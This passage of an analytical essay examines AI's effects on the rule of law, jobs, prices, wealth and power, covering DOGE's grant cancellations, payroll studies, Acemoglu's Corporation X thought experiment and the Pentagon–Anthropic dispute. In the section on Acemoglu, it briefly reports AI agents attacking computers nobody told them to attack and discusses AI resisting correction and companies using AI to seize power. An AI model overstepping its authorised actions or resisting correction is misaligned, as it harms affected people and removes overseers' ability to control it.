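Colorado's programmers and the judges' assistants were careless, but Smuha also warns of a second scenario, in which a government knowingly uses algorithms to push through illiberal policies while claiming only to improve efficiency. She calls this "rule by law", meaning that the government still uses legal forms, but to exercise power rather than to limit it. Her examples include the cancellations of American research grants by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created in January 2025 and Elon Musk led at first. Hartzog and Silbey add that DOGE used AI to watch federal employees and to combine data that agencies had deliberately kept apart.

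The best-documented case is the National Endowment for the Humanities' cancellation of more than 1,400 grants in April 2025. Court papers later showed that DOGE staff had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked it to say, in no more than 120 characters, whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). ChatGPT classified a museum's plan to replace its heating and air conditioning as related to DEI. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York, Colleen McMahon, blocked the cancellations for members of the Authors Guild, finding that the government had probably violated their freedom of speech by punishing them for their viewpoints. The constitutional problem was the government's reason for cancelling the grants, so it would have existed even if an official had read every application carefully.

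At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a DOGE engineer used AI to mark contracts as "munchable", meaning that the department could do without them. ProPublica, which obtained the code, reported in June 2025 that the tool read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and valued some contracts worth thousands of dollars at $34 million. It marked more than 2,000 contracts. At least two dozen of these had ended by then, though the department said its staff had reviewed the decisions. American government contracts normally let an agency end them for its own convenience, so a contractor can recover some costs but usually can't challenge the decision on the grounds that the reason was bad. Using the tool this way was careless and possibly harmful to veterans, but it is weak evidence of damage to the rule of law.

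The evidence on visas is more mixed. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support of Hamas. In September, after a trial in Boston, Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech. But according to the testimony, government analysts had worked largely from the names of more than 5,000 people on Canary Mission, a private website that profiles critics of Israel. In a separate operation that spring, immigration officials used simple name matching to check about 1.3 million students against a police database. They ended the records of thousands, some of whom had faced only minor charges that prosecutors later dropped. Dozens of judges intervened, and the government restored the records in April.

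American courts could still stop such things, at least for people who sued. Suing became harder in August 2025, when the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that researchers who wanted cancelled health grants restored probably had to go to a specialised claims court, which can award money but generally can't order an agency to reinstate a grant. This change had nothing to do with AI, but it may matter more to a researcher than whether ChatGPT was used to read her application.

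### Would they have broken the rules anyway?

In most of these cases, the problem probably predated AI. Smuha herself writes that the Dutch authorities used an algorithm to scale up an already harsh and legalistic benefits policy. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed Hartzog and Silbey's article for Jotwell, an online law journal, thinks that trust in institutions and commitment to their rules were collapsing long before chatbots arrived, and that AI is speeding up the collapse.

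How much AI adds depends on how much labour the same act would have taken without it. Reading 1,400 grant descriptions at five minutes each takes about 117 hours, so two officials could have finished in a week and a half. ChatGPT therefore saved DOGE very little work, and a search for a few keywords would have served its purpose almost as well. Monitoring visa holders' social media takes far more labour. If a million visa holders have written 100 posts each, and an official needs ten seconds per post, reading them all would take one official around 140 years of full-time work. No government would hire enough people to do this, so surveillance on this scale is practical only with AI.

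People still have to choose the political aims that AI serves. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed a ban on Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Politicians chose to restrict the marches, and facial recognition made it credible to threaten everyone in a large crowd. Tens of thousands marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police took no action against ordinary participants.

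AI has two other effects, unrelated to speed. As Carlini warned about surveillance, a government that needs fewer staff has fewer people who might refuse an order or talk to the press. A system also outlasts the people who built it, and Smuha points out that a government with good intentions may leave behind infrastructure that a worse successor can use. Both effects are reasons to expect more damage in future, so they support the argument's second premise more than its first. So far the record shows AI making existing disregard for the law easier and faster, with little sign that it has caused a government to disregard the law in the first place.

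### Cheaper help and more uniform decisions

The self-represented people in Charlotin's database can also count as evidence for the other side. Many turned to a chatbot because they couldn't get a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that poor Americans get no legal help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. If the rule of law requires that ordinary people be able to use the courts, as most accounts hold, the legal system was falling short long before ChatGPT was released.

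Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, made this the centre of his reply to Hartzog and Silbey. According to Horwitz, Perlman asks what they are comparing AI with, since for many people the alternative to imperfect help is no help at all rather than a competent lawyer. Perlman is hardly neutral, because his school has embraced AI and he drafted the reply with Claude, but his question is fair. Charlotin's database, like other incident databases, can't be used to answer it, because it omits successes such as a tenant who used a chatbot to find a real defence and won.

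Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, think AI could give citizens accurate information about their rights but could also leave officials less accountable. Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, expect gains in efficiency and access only where institutions provide oversight and safeguards. Optimists most need evidence that people with AI help win more of the cases they ought to win, and neither paper measures this.

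An older argument for automation, which Citron attributes to its supporters, is that it interprets the rules the same way every time. This uniformity is valuable because a claimant's benefits shouldn't depend on which caseworker she gets. Treating like cases alike is central to the rule of law, and lawyers in the tradition of A.V. Dicey have long distrusted the discretion of officials.

Automation applies a rule uniformly even when the rule is wrong. Colorado's system consistently denied cancer patients health cover that the law gave them. However, correcting a mistake in code helps everyone at once, whereas retraining 500 caseworkers with different bad habits may take years. Whether automation makes decisions more lawful therefore depends a good deal on safeguards such as testing, published rules, a log of each decision and someone with the duty to fix errors quickly, most of which Colorado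 lacked.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Parties to the treaty must ensure that AI systems don't undermine democratic institutions, including the independence of the courts. Where a system significantly affects someone's human rights, they must ensure that the person can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to a competent authority.

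The treaty binds only states that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council. More than a dozen parties signed it in the first year, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Japan, but fewer than five ratified it. Signing alone commits a government to little more than not defeating the treaty's purpose, so the American signature, made under the Biden administration, gave grant holders no claim against DOGE.

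Even a state that ratifies the convention keeps considerable freedom. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state must address the risks but can choose its own measures instead of applying the treaty's obligations directly. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Like European Union law, it probably doesn't count fixed formulas, such as the ones in Colorado, as AI. It also doesn't create a court. The parties report to one another at a conference, and people with complaints must rely on their own country's courts or, in the Council's member states, on the European Court of Human Rights.

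## Job losses, prices and the concentration of wealth

Critics of careless AI use also object to its economic effects, and they usually combine three claims: that AI lowers total welfare, that it shifts income from workers to owners of capital (such as software, machines and company shares), and that it concentrates wealth in a few firms. Each can be true without the others. A country can get richer while its workers get poorer, and one company can collect the profits that a hundred rivals used to share without any worker losing income. The first claim has to be tested by adding up everyone's gains and losses, the second with evidence about jobs and wages, and the third with evidence about profits and ownership.

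### Why weak automation can be worse for workers

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the best-known account of how automation affects workers. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people for it, which pushes wages down. But the task also becomes cheaper, so prices fall or profits rise, and customers or owners spend the difference on other things that people make, which raises demand for workers. Technology can also create new tasks for people, such as computer programming. Wages rise or fall depending on which of these effects is larger.

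Suppose a company pays a worker 100 a day to answer customers' questions, and a machine that answers them equally well costs 98. The company switches and saves 2. Society also gains 2 if the worker finds another job in which she produces 100. The 98 that used to be wages now goes to the machine's owner, though some of it pays the people who build and run the machine. If the worker's next job is worth only 80, she loses 20, the company still saves 2, and society is 18 worse off.

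| | Weak machine | Excellent machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the machine | 98 | 20 |
| Company's saving | 2 | 80 |
| Society's gain if her next job is worth 100 | 2 | 80 |
| Society's gain if her next job is worth 80 | −18 | 60 |
| Society's gain if she never works again | −98 | −20 |

The worker loses the same job in either case, but the excellent machine frees 80 for lower prices or new spending, which creates work for other people and perhaps for her. If her next job is worth 80, the saving is also four times her loss. The weak machine creates almost no new demand, and it saves too little to make up her loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this weaker kind "so-so" automation, and their examples include self-checkout tills and automated phone lines. Gary Marcus's worry about mediocre AI therefore has an economic counterpart, because a system can be just good enough to replace someone without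 making anyone else much better off.

This comparison is about a single job. Excellent AI would be worth using for far more jobs, so it could displace more people overall. If it also did new tasks better than people, workers would lose the benefit of those tasks.

Companies may also ignore costs that fall on their customers. If a machine saves a company 2 but its worse answers waste customers' time worth 5, society loses 3 even if the displaced worker immediately finds an equally good job. In *Harms of AI* (2021), Acemoglu argued that employers automate too much because they ignore such costs and the cost to workers who can't find similar jobs. He also warned of companies using AI to manipulate customers and watch employees. His paper, one of the more careful economic versions of the case against irresponsible use, blames companies' choices and the absence of regulation rather than anything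 inherent in the technology.

There is strong evidence that automation by earlier machines shifted income. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation explains 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016, mainly because wages fell behind for people who did routine work in rapidly automating industries.

### How much AI adds to productivity

Whether today's AI is "so-so" depends on how much it saves. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the effect on total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital:

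productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

About 20% of American work tasks are exposed to AI, and Acemoglu assumes that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI reduces labour costs by an average of 27%. Since labour is a little over half of total costs, the overall saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over the decade. He then reduces this because the experiments used easy tasks with a clear measure of success. According to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026), he still put the gain at roughly 0.55% in June 2026 and added that very large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI".

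Acemoglu's estimate implies an extra 0.05 or 0.06 percentage points of productivity growth a year. That is tiny compared with American productivity growth, which has averaged about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* The estimate is also nearly impossible to check against national statistics, because productivity growth often swings by more than a whole point from one year to the next. A long boom could prove Acemoglu wrong, but ordinary growth wouldn't confirm his estimate.

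Acemoglu's inputs look dated. The 20% comes from a 2023 study of what language models could then do, the 23% from research on computer vision, and the 27% from two early experiments on writing and customer support. If companies profitably automated all the exposed tasks and cut costs by 30%, the same formula would give 6%, about nine times his first figure. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* applied his formula in 2025 to a wider range of jobs and more recent estimates of savings. It projected that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. That is still small, and it falls within Acemoglu's range for GDP of 1.1% to 1.6%.

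The formula may also leave out too much. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole economic effect but excludes the most important channels before he starts calculating. Faster scientific discovery is the obvious candidate, since a new drug or battery can be worth far more than the research time AI saved. This objection has become stronger as models have started to prove major theorems, and Acemoglu himself now praises "the way proofs are being done" in Lichtenberg's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026). But much office work lacks the clear test of success that a theorem has, so his discount for harder tasks may still be partly right.

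In the same interview, Acemoglu said there was little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. That is hard to reconcile with Denmark, where most employers in occupations highly exposed to AI had introduced chatbots in some form by late 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 such occupations there. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 93% of workers had used them at work, but only 19% said they saved more than an hour a day.

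### Young workers and slower hiring

The most discussed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll records of ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2025) ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with, and compared employment in them by age since the release of ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations showed no such drop. The estimate controlled for shocks that affected a whole firm, such as a collapse in its sales. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised the figure to 16% that November.

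The latest figure is 19%, but it measures something slightly different from the original 13%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, compare young people in the two most exposed fifths of occupations with everyone else their age. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the first group and grew by about 10% in the second. The first group therefore has 81% (0.89 ÷ 1.10) of the jobs it would have had if it had grown as fast as the second, which is a gap of 19%. The gap by this measure was 15% a year earlier, so it has widened by four percentage points, rather than the six implied by comparing 19% with 13%.

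Most of the gap comes from companies hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work, and in those that rely on textbook knowledge. Experienced workers have gained jobs in occupations that depend more on practice. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or allow for rising interest rates.

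Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. After they improved their data, the estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring also became more sensitive to the choice of statistical method. They now describe the results as "early, descriptive indicators", and they find no widespread job losses across the economy.

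The Danish records are the best reason to doubt that AI is responsible. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but it was no greater at firms that had adopted chatbots than at firms that hadn't. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the decline should have been greatest at the firms using them. Workers who used chatbots also didn't earn more or work fewer hours than similar colleagues, and the data are precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. However, the records stop in December 2024, before AI agents were very useful in offices. Some firms may also have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work later.

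More recent American evidence is mixed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. They found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't searching. But Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, reports that unemployment since late 2022 has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young, because people who lose their jobs take longer to find new ones.

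These results can all be true. A graduate who would once have become a programmer may be working in a shop. That leaves unemployment unchanged, but she misses the training that leads to better-paid work. Slower hiring is also less visible than mass layoffs. Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects another year of little hiring and little firing, with the layoffs merely delayed. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, also think AI may be affecting hiring rather than unemployment.

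Evidence on wages is thinner and partly contradicts the payroll study. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used records of what people ask Claude to do and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in heavily exposed occupations after 2023, with no effect on employment. In the payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer jobs for the young and little change in base pay. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, estimated that 5.8 million workers are losing $28 billion a year in wages, or about $4,800 each. If they are right, income is already moving from workers to owners. But they found the largest effect, 24.3%, among service workers, many of whom do physical work that a chatbot can't, so something other than AI may be affecting their pay.

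### Rents and grocery prices

AI can also raise the prices people pay. Since 2022, tenants and governments have accused RealPage, a Texan company whose software recommends rents, of helping landlords avoid competing. Normally, a landlord with empty flats cuts the rent from $2,000 to $1,900 and attracts tenants from the building next door, whose landlord then has to cut rents too. The US Justice Department, which sued in August 2024, alleged that RealPage collected private data on rents and vacancies from competing landlords and used it to advise all of them, so that each could keep rents high without fear of being undercut. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said landlords were free to ignore its recommendations.

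In December 2024, White House economists estimated that such software cost tenants in the affected flats an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in 2023. These estimates depend on a model of what rents would have been without the software. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to a settlement without admitting fault or paying a fine. It would stop using competitors' private data to generate recommendations, and would train its models on private data only if the data was at least 12 months old.

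The harm in that case came from sharing data, which a court can forbid. Algorithms that learn independently to keep prices high may be harder to stop. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs in a simulated market settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating, and punished any program that undercut the others. Sara Fish and colleagues later got similar results with language models. Price-fixing is generally illegal in America only if competitors have agreed to it, and here there may be no agreement.

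Personalised prices raise a different problem, because the seller tries to charge each customer as much as she will pay. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative published a test in which 437 volunteers looked up the same groceries from the same shops at the same time on the delivery service Instacart. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest price for a product was on average 13% above the lowest. Instacart said the price tests were random and didn't use personal data, and it ended them within two weeks. The study shows that shoppers paid different prices without knowing it, but not that an algorithm had worked out who would pay more.

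Even real personalised pricing doesn't hurt every customer. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested it with the recruitment site ZipRecruiter and estimated that it would raise profits by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less, but those who paid more would lose more in total than the others gained. Personalised pricing therefore moves money from buyers to owners, and does so more effectively the more accurate its predictions are.

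### Who owns the gains

By some measures, workers' share of income was already at a record low before AI agents spread. It fell to 53.8% of American business output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. But it has been falling since about 2000, so AI can't have caused most of the decline.

The evidence that wealth is becoming concentrated in a few firms is more direct. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025 and made a profit of about $120 billion in the year to January 2026. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and OpenAI at $852 billion in March. Nvidia has already earned its profit, whereas these two valuations depend on expected future profits. OpenAI lost billions of dollars in 2025, and competition may pass much of the expected gain to customers.

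Who owns the firms matters as much as how many there are. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, a non-profit foundation held about 26%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Among American households, the richest tenth own about 87% of shares, excluding those in workplace pension funds, and the poorest half own about 1%. If 30 of the 98 in the earlier example ends up as profit for shareholders, about 26 goes to the richest tenth.

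But none of these figures shows that AI companies made anyone poorer, since a founder can become a billionaire by selling something that leaves every customer better off. To show that wealth has moved from workers to owners, critics need to connect these profits to lower wages or higher prices. So far, the link to higher rents is much better documented than the link to lower wages.

### Consumers, cheaper expertise and the long run

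AI's users also benefit from it, and national accounts miss most of this benefit because many chatbots are free. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and estimated from the answers that it was worth $97 billion to them in 2024. That is more than three times the wage loss that Edlich and Slok calculated. Survey answers about hypothetical payments are unreliable, but on these figures the gains would have to be overstated more than threefold for consumers and workers together to have lost from AI. The claim that AI already lowers total welfare therefore has little support, although the people who benefit aren't necessarily those who lose.

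AI can also help people do work that used to require rare expertise. In a study of a customer support centre, a chatbot raised the productivity of beginners by about a third and barely helped the best agents. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, often into IT support or office work that requires no formal qualification. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but too few people switched to affect average pay. Chatbots may not have caused these moves, since ambitious people may be more likely both to use chatbots and to change jobs. Making expertise more widely available also lowers its value, so experts may lose out when newcomers gain.

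Optimists point out that machines have replaced workers for two centuries and wages have risen enormously. About 60% of Americans now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. But the gains can take longer than a working life to reach workers. The historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by 12%.

Demand for labour doesn't automatically recover after automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that from 1947 to 1987, automation reduced demand for American labour by about 0.5% a year and new tasks raised it by about as much. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by 0.7% a year and new tasks offset only half of that. In Danish workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had already taken on work that didn't exist before, including checking the chatbots' output. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on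 the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) expects painful changes and lower pay for many workers over years or decades, but no lasting mass unemployment.

### When replacing a worker is irresponsible

If a company replaces employees with a system that does their job better and more cheaply, they suffer a real loss, but usually nobody has wronged them. If societies had always forbidden such losses, most people would still work on farms. Lost livelihoods therefore don't fit well on a list of harms caused by irresponsible use, even if the losses turn out to be large.

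Some employers are careless when they replace workers with AI. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice system. Staff said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank admitted that it hadn't properly considered its needs, apologised and offered the workers their jobs back. This meets the ordinary test of negligence, since the bank could easily have checked its needs before putting staff through a redundancy. A careful employer would also give notice and help people retrain, though people disagree about what it owes them beyond what the law and their contracts require.

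In other cases, governments are at fault. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated that the United States taxed labour at over 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. Suppose 15 of the 100 that a company pays for its worker is tax, and the machine that costs 98 is untaxed. The government can spend the tax on something else, so the worker's cost to society is only 85. Replacing her saves the company 2 but costs society 13. The manager who buys the machine is only responding to prices, which legislators could change. Acemoglu wants them to reconsider how they tax wages and capital gains, and to support AI that makes workers more productive.

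## Concentration of power in companies and governments

Wealth often brings power, but people can also gain power without getting richer. Power here means the ability to make decisions for others who can neither refuse nor reverse them. It becomes concentrated when fewer people hold it and they face fewer checks.

Suppose a welfare office with a million claimants replaces its 300 caseworkers with an AI system that costs the same, and its director's salary doesn't change. Before the change, the director would have needed many caseworkers' help to stop payments to people who criticised the government, and some would have refused, told a journalist or deliberately lost the file. Now she only has to change an instruction. Claimants can still sue, but until a court rules, she alone decides whether they get the money they need for rent.

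### Acemoglu's thought experiment

Acemoglu (2024), in *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong*, used a thought experiment to argue that AI can threaten democracy before AGI exists. By AGI he means a superintelligence that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. He thought it highly unlikely that anyone was on the path to building one, but he assumed for the sake of argument that someone would:

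1. AGI arrives at some time T, say 2040. Until then AI systems don't act on their own. If they start to do so earlier, that day is T.
2. One year before T, AI is already highly capable and people still control it. Acemoglu calls these people Corporation X, though they could also be a government or a consortium.
3. Corporation X can use its AI for any purpose, so it can destroy democracy if it wants to.
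4. Even if it only wants profit, it may destroy democracy as a by-product, for example by pushing inequality past the level that a democracy can bear.
5. The threat that people expect from AGI therefore arrives before AGI does, and building an AGI that shares human goals would not remove it.

On this view, a technology's risks depend on who controls it, what they want and which rules bind them. Acemoglu points out that no amount of research into car safety would have stopped the man who drove into a crowd in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017. He wants stronger institutions to restrain technology companies, and stronger democratic action to hold governments that control AI accountable.

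### How weak is AI a year before AGI?

Acemoglu's definition of T combines two events that may come years apart. The agents of 2026 can work for long stretches without direction, and some of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack. If that counts as acting on their own, T has already passed, yet no company could have ended democracy with its models a year earlier. The argument therefore needs a stricter definition of acting on its own, such as pursuing goals that nobody gave the system and resisting correction. But then it assumes that AI stays obedient until it is almost superintelligent, which many people who fear loss of control doubt.

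*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026, Amodei thought it might be only a year or two away. A slightly less capable system that stayed obedient would still count as relatively weak if the company that owned it could switch it off, but the company and its AI together might be impossible for anyone else to stop.

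Acemoglu's experiment therefore supports the claim that people may do terrible things with AI before AI does them unprompted, and supports it well. It gives much less support to the claim that today's faulty products are the greater concern, because although people can still turn off both Corporation X's near-superintelligence and a welfare office's fraud detector, the two systems have little else in common.

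How much X could do a year before T also depends on the pace of progress. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. If AI could complete a two-month project alone at T, it could complete about a week's work alone a year earlier. No one knows whether that would be enough to overthrow a government, and Acemoglu doesn't explain how X would do it. A company would have to overcome or win over the police and the army. A government already commands both, so the argument is more convincing when X is a government.

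The route through profit is slower. Acemoglu's precedent is social media, which he thinks damaged democracy unintentionally. The evidence for that is disputed. In 2020, researchers working with Meta changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of thousands of users for three months around the American election, and found hardly any effect on political polarisation. They could not test what a decade of social media had done to the whole country. Inequality also usually takes more than a year to change a political system, though that process could start long before T.

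Acemoglu doesn't expect competition to help much, because Corporation X and a rival, Corporation Y, might make each other more ruthless. This is plausible when the harm falls on outsiders. If manipulating customers is profitable, a company that refuses to do it loses business to one that does. But if X deliberately tried to seize power, Y would be among the victims, so it would have strong reason to warn the government or use its own AI to resist, provided that it found out in time and X hadn't offered it a share of the power.

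Acemoglu is right that an aligned AI could still be dangerous if "aligned" means doing what its owner wants. But some developers also try to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including the developer. Acemoglu replies that X could use its technology however it liked, whatever guardrails it had built in. His objection is good if the owner can secretly retrain the model. The guardrails may still stop a customer or a junior employee, and they could constrain the owner too if outsiders could inspect the model and every change to it.

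### Fewer people to say no

Rulers have always needed other people to watch, arrest and sometimes shoot their opponents. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and many more part-time informers. As Carlini warned, AI can now do much of the surveillance that used to require people.

The best evidence that AI surveillance strengthens rulers comes from China. Martin Beraja and colleagues compared local governments' purchases of face recognition with records of unrest, and reported in 2023 that officials bought more of it after protests and that the purchases reduced later unrest. In the United States, there is more evidence of what the government hopes to do with such tools than of their effects. Immigration and Customs Enforcement agreed in April 2025 to pay the software company Palantir $30 million for a system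 to help choose whom to deport and track who had left.

Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders, or carry them out badly on purpose. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but within hours legislators got inside and voted to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited the vote partly to soldiers and police following orders half-heartedly. Colorado's caseworkers did something similar on a small scale when they worked around faulty benefits software, and a fully automated office would have had no caseworkers to do this.

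There is no well-documented case of a government replacing soldiers with AI because the soldiers might disobey. The evidence so far covers only what people can achieve by refusing orders. People also obey bad orders very often, as Dutch officials did when they took benefits away from innocent parents. Replacing people with AI may make little difference in an ordinary year but a great deal during an attempted coup.

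Military competition could push in the same direction. *Keep The Future Human* warns that generals may have to defer constantly to AI, or put it in charge, to avoid giving the enemy a decisive advantage. This would weaken generals as well as soldiers, so power would not simply move to the top.

### Suppliers and elections

A government that relies on a few companies for AI gives those companies some power over it. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off certain services to an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's computers. Many people will welcome that decision, but Microsoft made it without any input from voters or courts. Microsoft's power was limited, though, since the unit reportedly moved its data elsewhere.

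Money can also help decide who writes the rules. In America much of it goes through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Sledge (2026) tracked their spending on the 2026 elections in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to the summary of his findings in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two largest AI networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, supporting or opposing a single candidate, Alex Bores, who lost in June. Bores had written an AI regulation bill in the New York state legislature.

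The industry was divided. An OpenAI executive and investors in the company largely funded Leading the Future. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the group aims to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who promote them. Anthropic, which favours some regulation, gave $20 million to a group linked to Public First.

Campaign money is not power in the strict sense, because voters can reject the candidates it supports, as many apparently did in November. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, including the South Carolina candidate. Candidates lose for many reasons, though, and the $21.3 million may still deter legislators elsewhere from proposing bills. Election results can't show how often that happens.

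Voters can judge political advertising better if they know who paid for it. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, although it had reported $34 million in cash.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest recent conflict over who decides how a government uses AI began in autumn 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the military banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon wanted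 Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, which mattered less when nobody had time to combine billions of records into a file on each person. A promise to do only what is lawful offers little protection against uses of AI that the law does not yet address.

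On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept. If it didn't, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, which implied that Claude was a danger to national security, and cut it off from defence work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions, which implied that Claude was essential.

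Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Agencies that depended on them, such as the Pentagon, had up to six months to stop. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

The government's side has a serious democratic argument. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and a military can't easily plan around software whose maker decides what it may do. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

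In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled largely for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand and gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allows. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies. Officials had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not see how the military used a model, alter it or shut it down once it was installed. The government then argued that a future update might be "poisoned". The judge noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior official had emailed Anthropic to say they were "very close" to a deal.

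A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September. It voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that Hegseth had made under a different law, and rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause important military operations to fail. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk because of what it does, whatever its motives. CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, fears that the government could now use the law to coerce any contractor. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and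 upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

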